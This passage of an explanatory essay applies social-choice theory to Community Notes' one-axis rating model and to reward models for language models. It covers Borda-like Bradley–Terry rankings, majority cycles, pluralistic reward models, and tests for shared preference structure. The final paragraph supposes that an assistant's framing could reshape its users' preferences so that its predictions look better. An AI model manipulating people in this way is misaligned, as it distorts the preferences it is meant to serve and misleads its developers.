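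In the table, the middle rater happens to be at zero, so the quality ranking and the majority ranking agree. If that rater moves to 0.2, their predicted rating is 0.8 for B and 0.6 for A. A majority now prefers B, but A still has the higher quality score, and the system is supposed to rank A higher in this case. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the main axis. The median rater is likely to belong to the larger cluster, so majority rule would mostly follow that side, whereas zero is meant to lie between the two clusters.

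However, no method that uses only the ratings can determine where zero is. Suppose we subtract 1 from every rater's position and add each note's position to its quality. All the predicted ratings stay the same, but the quality scores become −0.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.5 for C. The new ranking is B, C, A, which is the ranking that a rater at 1 had before. Gamba and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind can reverse the order of any two notes with different positions.

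In practice, the penalties determine where the model puts zero. Gamba and colleagues show that, if quality is unrelated to which side a note favours, the model's zero lies between the truly neutral rater and the average one. With equal penalties, it was about halfway in their simulations unless the average rater was far from neutral. A heavier penalty on quality, such as X uses, moves it closer to neutral. But if one side writes better notes, a very heavy penalty on quality hides the difference, because quality scores are smallest overall when they show no difference between the sides.

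X could use outside information to set the zero point, for example by having experts rate some of the notes or by checking whether notes cite sources. It would then have to defend its choice of experts or its definition of quality. That seems better than letting a penalty weight determine the zero point, because people could see which choice they were disputing.

### What the axis captures and misses

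Andreou and Sirivianos report that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the axis with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries. They found that it matched the left-right divide and overlapped somewhat with hostility to elites.

To see whether one axis is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2 per cent of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest with different numbers of axes, and predicted the hidden ones. They used 55.7 million ratings from the data that X released in July 2026:

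| Axes | Typical error on hidden ratings | Improvement from the last axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.377 | |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.001 |

The second axis improves prediction about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. When Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the ratings, a model with two axes predicted no better than one with none. Each axis still accounted for about half the variation in the notes' positions, so accounting for a large share of that variation is not evidence that an axis is real.

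Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. They also estimated raters' positions without the notes on these two subjects, then predicted ratings of the omitted notes. The second axis reduced the prediction error more than the first did, so raters seem to carry some attitude besides left–right politics from one subject to another. It is less clear that this attitude is trust in institutions, because nobody asked the raters about trust and the second axis in this test was about as similar to the first axis of the main analysis as to the second.

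X is less likely to publish notes that divide raters on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. Adding the axis to the model would show that raters at one end of it find the most divisive notes helpful, whereas a model with one axis makes those notes look mediocre. This would not by itself get them published, because their quality scores are low with or without the second axis. X would still have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

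In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) defend using one axis. A typical rater has rated fewer than 1 per cent of the notes, so positions on extra axes may pick up noise. The test on hidden ratings gives evidence against this concern for the second axis, at least on average, but supports it for the third. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses 200 dimensions, but for a different purpose, to measure how similar raters are.

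With two axes, the predicted preferences need not be single-crossing. Suppose that notes a, b and c have equal quality and positions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the positions on each axis and adding the results gives these predictions:

| Rater's position | a | b | c | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | b, c, a |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | 0 | c, a, b |

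This is Condorcet's cycle. Community Notes would still produce consistent quality scores, because it never holds majority votes between notes and numerical scores can't form a cycle. The reason to use one axis here is therefore that there is too little data, not that cycles need to be prevented.

### Manipulating the ratings

Single-crossing preferences allow strategyproof rules based on medians, but Community Notes doesn't use one. Goyal and colleagues explain that a note's quality score is roughly the average of its ratings, after adjusting for each rater's generosity and viewpoint. Raters can therefore gain by exaggerating, as members could when the town committee averaged their favourite tax rates.

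Raters can also disguise their positions. A new rater's estimated position starts near zero, so the model treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the system is very sensitive to biased raters and suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes.

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose adjusted ratings track the quality scores of the notes they have rated. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, adding false ratings from coordinated groups. With the new weights, the attacked notes' scores moved 8 to 39 per cent less by their measure. The method also needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to get equally close to its own later estimates. It did better on artificial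 data for which they knew the true quality, which suggests that it doesn't just reach a wrong answer sooner. The method limits the damage from false ratings but doesn't make the system strategyproof.

### One reward score for everyone

Companies that train language models also have to combine many people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard Bradley–Terry formula says that the share of people who prefer answer x to answer y is

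e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) and r(y) are the scores. The share is above half exactly when x has the higher score. If x scores higher than y and y higher than z, then x scores higher than z, so the predicted majority relation is always transitive.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that some set of scores matches the majority's choice between every two answers if and only if there is no majority cycle. If there is no cycle and no tie, we can score the answers by numbering them from the bottom of the majority ranking to the top. If there is a cycle, an answer in it would need a higher score than itself, which is impossible. For Condorcet's three voters, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three alternatives the same score, so it predicts an even split for each pair, although the real votes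 are two to one.

Even without a cycle, the fitted scores can contradict the majority. Take the 100 voters from the comparison of majority rule with the Borda count, 60 of whom rank A, B, C and 40 of whom rank B, C, A. Suppose that everyone compares every pair, and the developers may give each answer whatever score fits best:

| Comparison | Actual share, per cent | Predicted share, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
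| A over B | 60 | 42 |
| A over C | 60 | 78 |
| B over C | 100 | 82 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people prefer A. This is because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and B wins 140 comparisons while A wins 120. When people compare every pair equally often, the scores therefore rank answers in the same order as the Borda count.

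These 100 people have single-peaked preferences on the axis A–B–C, so majority rule gives a consistent ranking with A on top. A shared axis does not help if the method for combining preferences does not follow majority rule. Maskin defends the Borda count, but developers who use this formula may not realize they have chosen something close to it.

### Whether answers would cycle

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost inevitable. If at least three people rank n answers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This result assumes that each person's ranking comes from drawing answers one at a time, with fixed weights that make some answers more likely to come early. If all the weights are equal, the model is the impartial culture.

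With 20 answers there are 1,140 sets of three. If three people rank the answers at random, each set has a one in 18 chance of forming a cycle, so we should expect about 63 cycles. If the three people share an axis, there are none. Unequal weights can make some answers more popular than others, but they still leave out shared structure, because how someone ranks two answers doesn't help predict how they rank two others. Real people are surely more predictable. Someone who prefers the more cautious of two answers about a medicine will probably prefer the more cautious of another two.

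In the national election surveys, cycles among three parties were far rarer than they would have been if voters had ranked the parties at random. That is a reason to doubt the assumption of random rankings, but it doesn't show that cycles would also be rare among a language model's answers. One prompt can have thousands of possible answers, and no election campaign has arranged them from left to right. However, many of them would differ only in wording, and a cycle among three nearly identical answers does little harm.

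Developers can also train a language model without giving each answer a single score. *Nash learning from human feedback* estimates, for each pair of answers, the share of people who prefer one to the other, then trains the model to do as well as possible against any rival model. In Condorcet's cycle, the trained model would give each of the three answers a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the method mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If people's preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so the model gives everyone that answer.

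### Giving each user an ideal point

Another approach is to score answers differently for different users. A separate model for each user would need a lot of data from each one, so developers look for a few patterns that many users share. A *low-rank* reward model treats each user's preferences as a mixture of K such patterns. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with Coombs's ideal points. One version learns a map on which similar answers lie close together and places K typical ideal points on it. Each user's ideal point is a weighted average of these, and the user tends to prefer answers closer to it.

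For a new user, the computer can keep the map and the typical points fixed and estimate only that user's K weights, which takes far fewer comparisons.

As with budgets, whether majority rule gives a consistent ranking depends on how many ways users can differ, not on how many dimensions the map has. In another version of PAL, a user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the scores of K typical users. With K = 2, the difference between a user's scores for two answers is linear in w, the weight on the first typical user, so preferences over the answers to any one prompt are single-crossing, however many features the answers have. With K = 3, users can spread over a triangle, and majorities can cycle if the three typical users have the rankings in Condorcet's cycle. In the version with ideal points, even K = 2 does not guarantee single-crossing preferences, because the learned map can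 bend the line of users into a curve.

Chen and colleagues report that PAL matched strong existing reward models on comparisons of text summaries and images, using small networks on top of existing models. They also found that the people who compare answers for current datasets often follow a rigid rubric, which removes many of the differences in their judgments. If one score predicts such data well, the instructions may be the reason, much as party discipline can make Congress look one-dimensional.

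### Testing for structure

An AI system that collects preferences from many users could check for shared structure before relying on it. The simplest test, which Andreou and Sirivianos ran, is to add dimensions one at a time and see whether each improves predictions of hidden comparisons, with shuffled data as a control. This works even if each person has compared only a few pairs. But it only shows how many dimensions help with prediction, not whether preferences are single-peaked or majorities are consistent.

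Testing for those requires the same people to rank the same three or more answers. Suppose 200 users each rank five answers to a prompt. The system could find the axis that fits the most rankings from half of the users, then count how many rankings from the other half fit it. Any given axis fits 16 of the 120 possible rankings, so about 13 per cent of random rankings would fit. The search for the best axis doesn't affect this baseline because it doesn't use the second half's rankings.

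The same rankings would allow a direct count of majority cycles. Five answers per prompt contain ten sets of three, so 100 prompts would give 1,000 sets, about 88 of which would cycle if a large group ranked at random. Resampling the users would show which cycles might be due to chance. The count would have to use people's actual rankings, because a model with one axis predicts no cycles, whatever the users think.

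Good predictions for a whole population can also hide large errors for groups within it. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group prefer answer A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures correctly predicts 50 per cent overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting what one user wants does not show that a system represents the disagreement among all its users.

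### Predicting preferences and deciding for people

Assuming an axis is often reasonable when predicting preferences. Most people have rated very little, and a rough guess based on similar users is better than none. If the guess is wrong, the user's next choice can correct it. Using the assumed axis to make a decision for everyone is riskier, because the decision can override preferences that people have expressed.

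Suppose that 100 users of a shared assistant must choose whether its answers should be short, medium or long. The developers assume that medium is the compromise, so they replace each ranking that doesn't fit with the nearest one that does:

| Users | Actual ranking | Ranking after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Short, long, medium | Short, medium, long |
| 33 | Long, short, medium | Long, medium, short |
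| 32 | Medium, short, long | Medium, short, long |

In the changed rankings, medium beats short by 65 to 35 and long by 67 to 33. In the actual rankings, short beats medium by 68 to 32 and long by 67 to 33. The developers would therefore choose medium, the length that 68 of the 100 users like least. They would also choose medium if they asked only for favourites and took the median. These users share an axis with short in the middle, and the developers could have found it from the ballots.

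When an axis fits users' preferences, it guarantees a consistent majority ranking and allows a strategyproof rule. Strategyproofness matters more if users learn that their feedback changes the system. But neither Community Notes nor the standard reward model uses a strategyproof rule, so neither gets this benefit. It also isn't enough for most users to fit the axis. Those who don't may have an unusual need that the designers overlooked, so it seems wrong to treat their answers as noise.

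Those who supply the alternatives also influence the result. On Community Notes, 71 per cent of notes lie on their author's side of the main axis, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, and the most active tenth of raters supply 61.5 per cent of the ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people decide which ones to show. X opened the system to automated writers in July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that readers saw, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. People still rate the notes, but they can choose only among those that people or automated writers have written.

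A language model talks to the people whose preferences it is supposed to learn, so, like the organizers of a discussion, it may change how they rank the answers to a question by the way it frames the question. If an assistant always presents energy policy as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, its users may start to think of it that way, and their later choices will fit that axis better. The model's predictions would improve because users' preferences had changed, not because it had learned what they already wanted. To distinguish the two, its developers would need to ask some users for their rankings before the assistant had discussed the subject with them.
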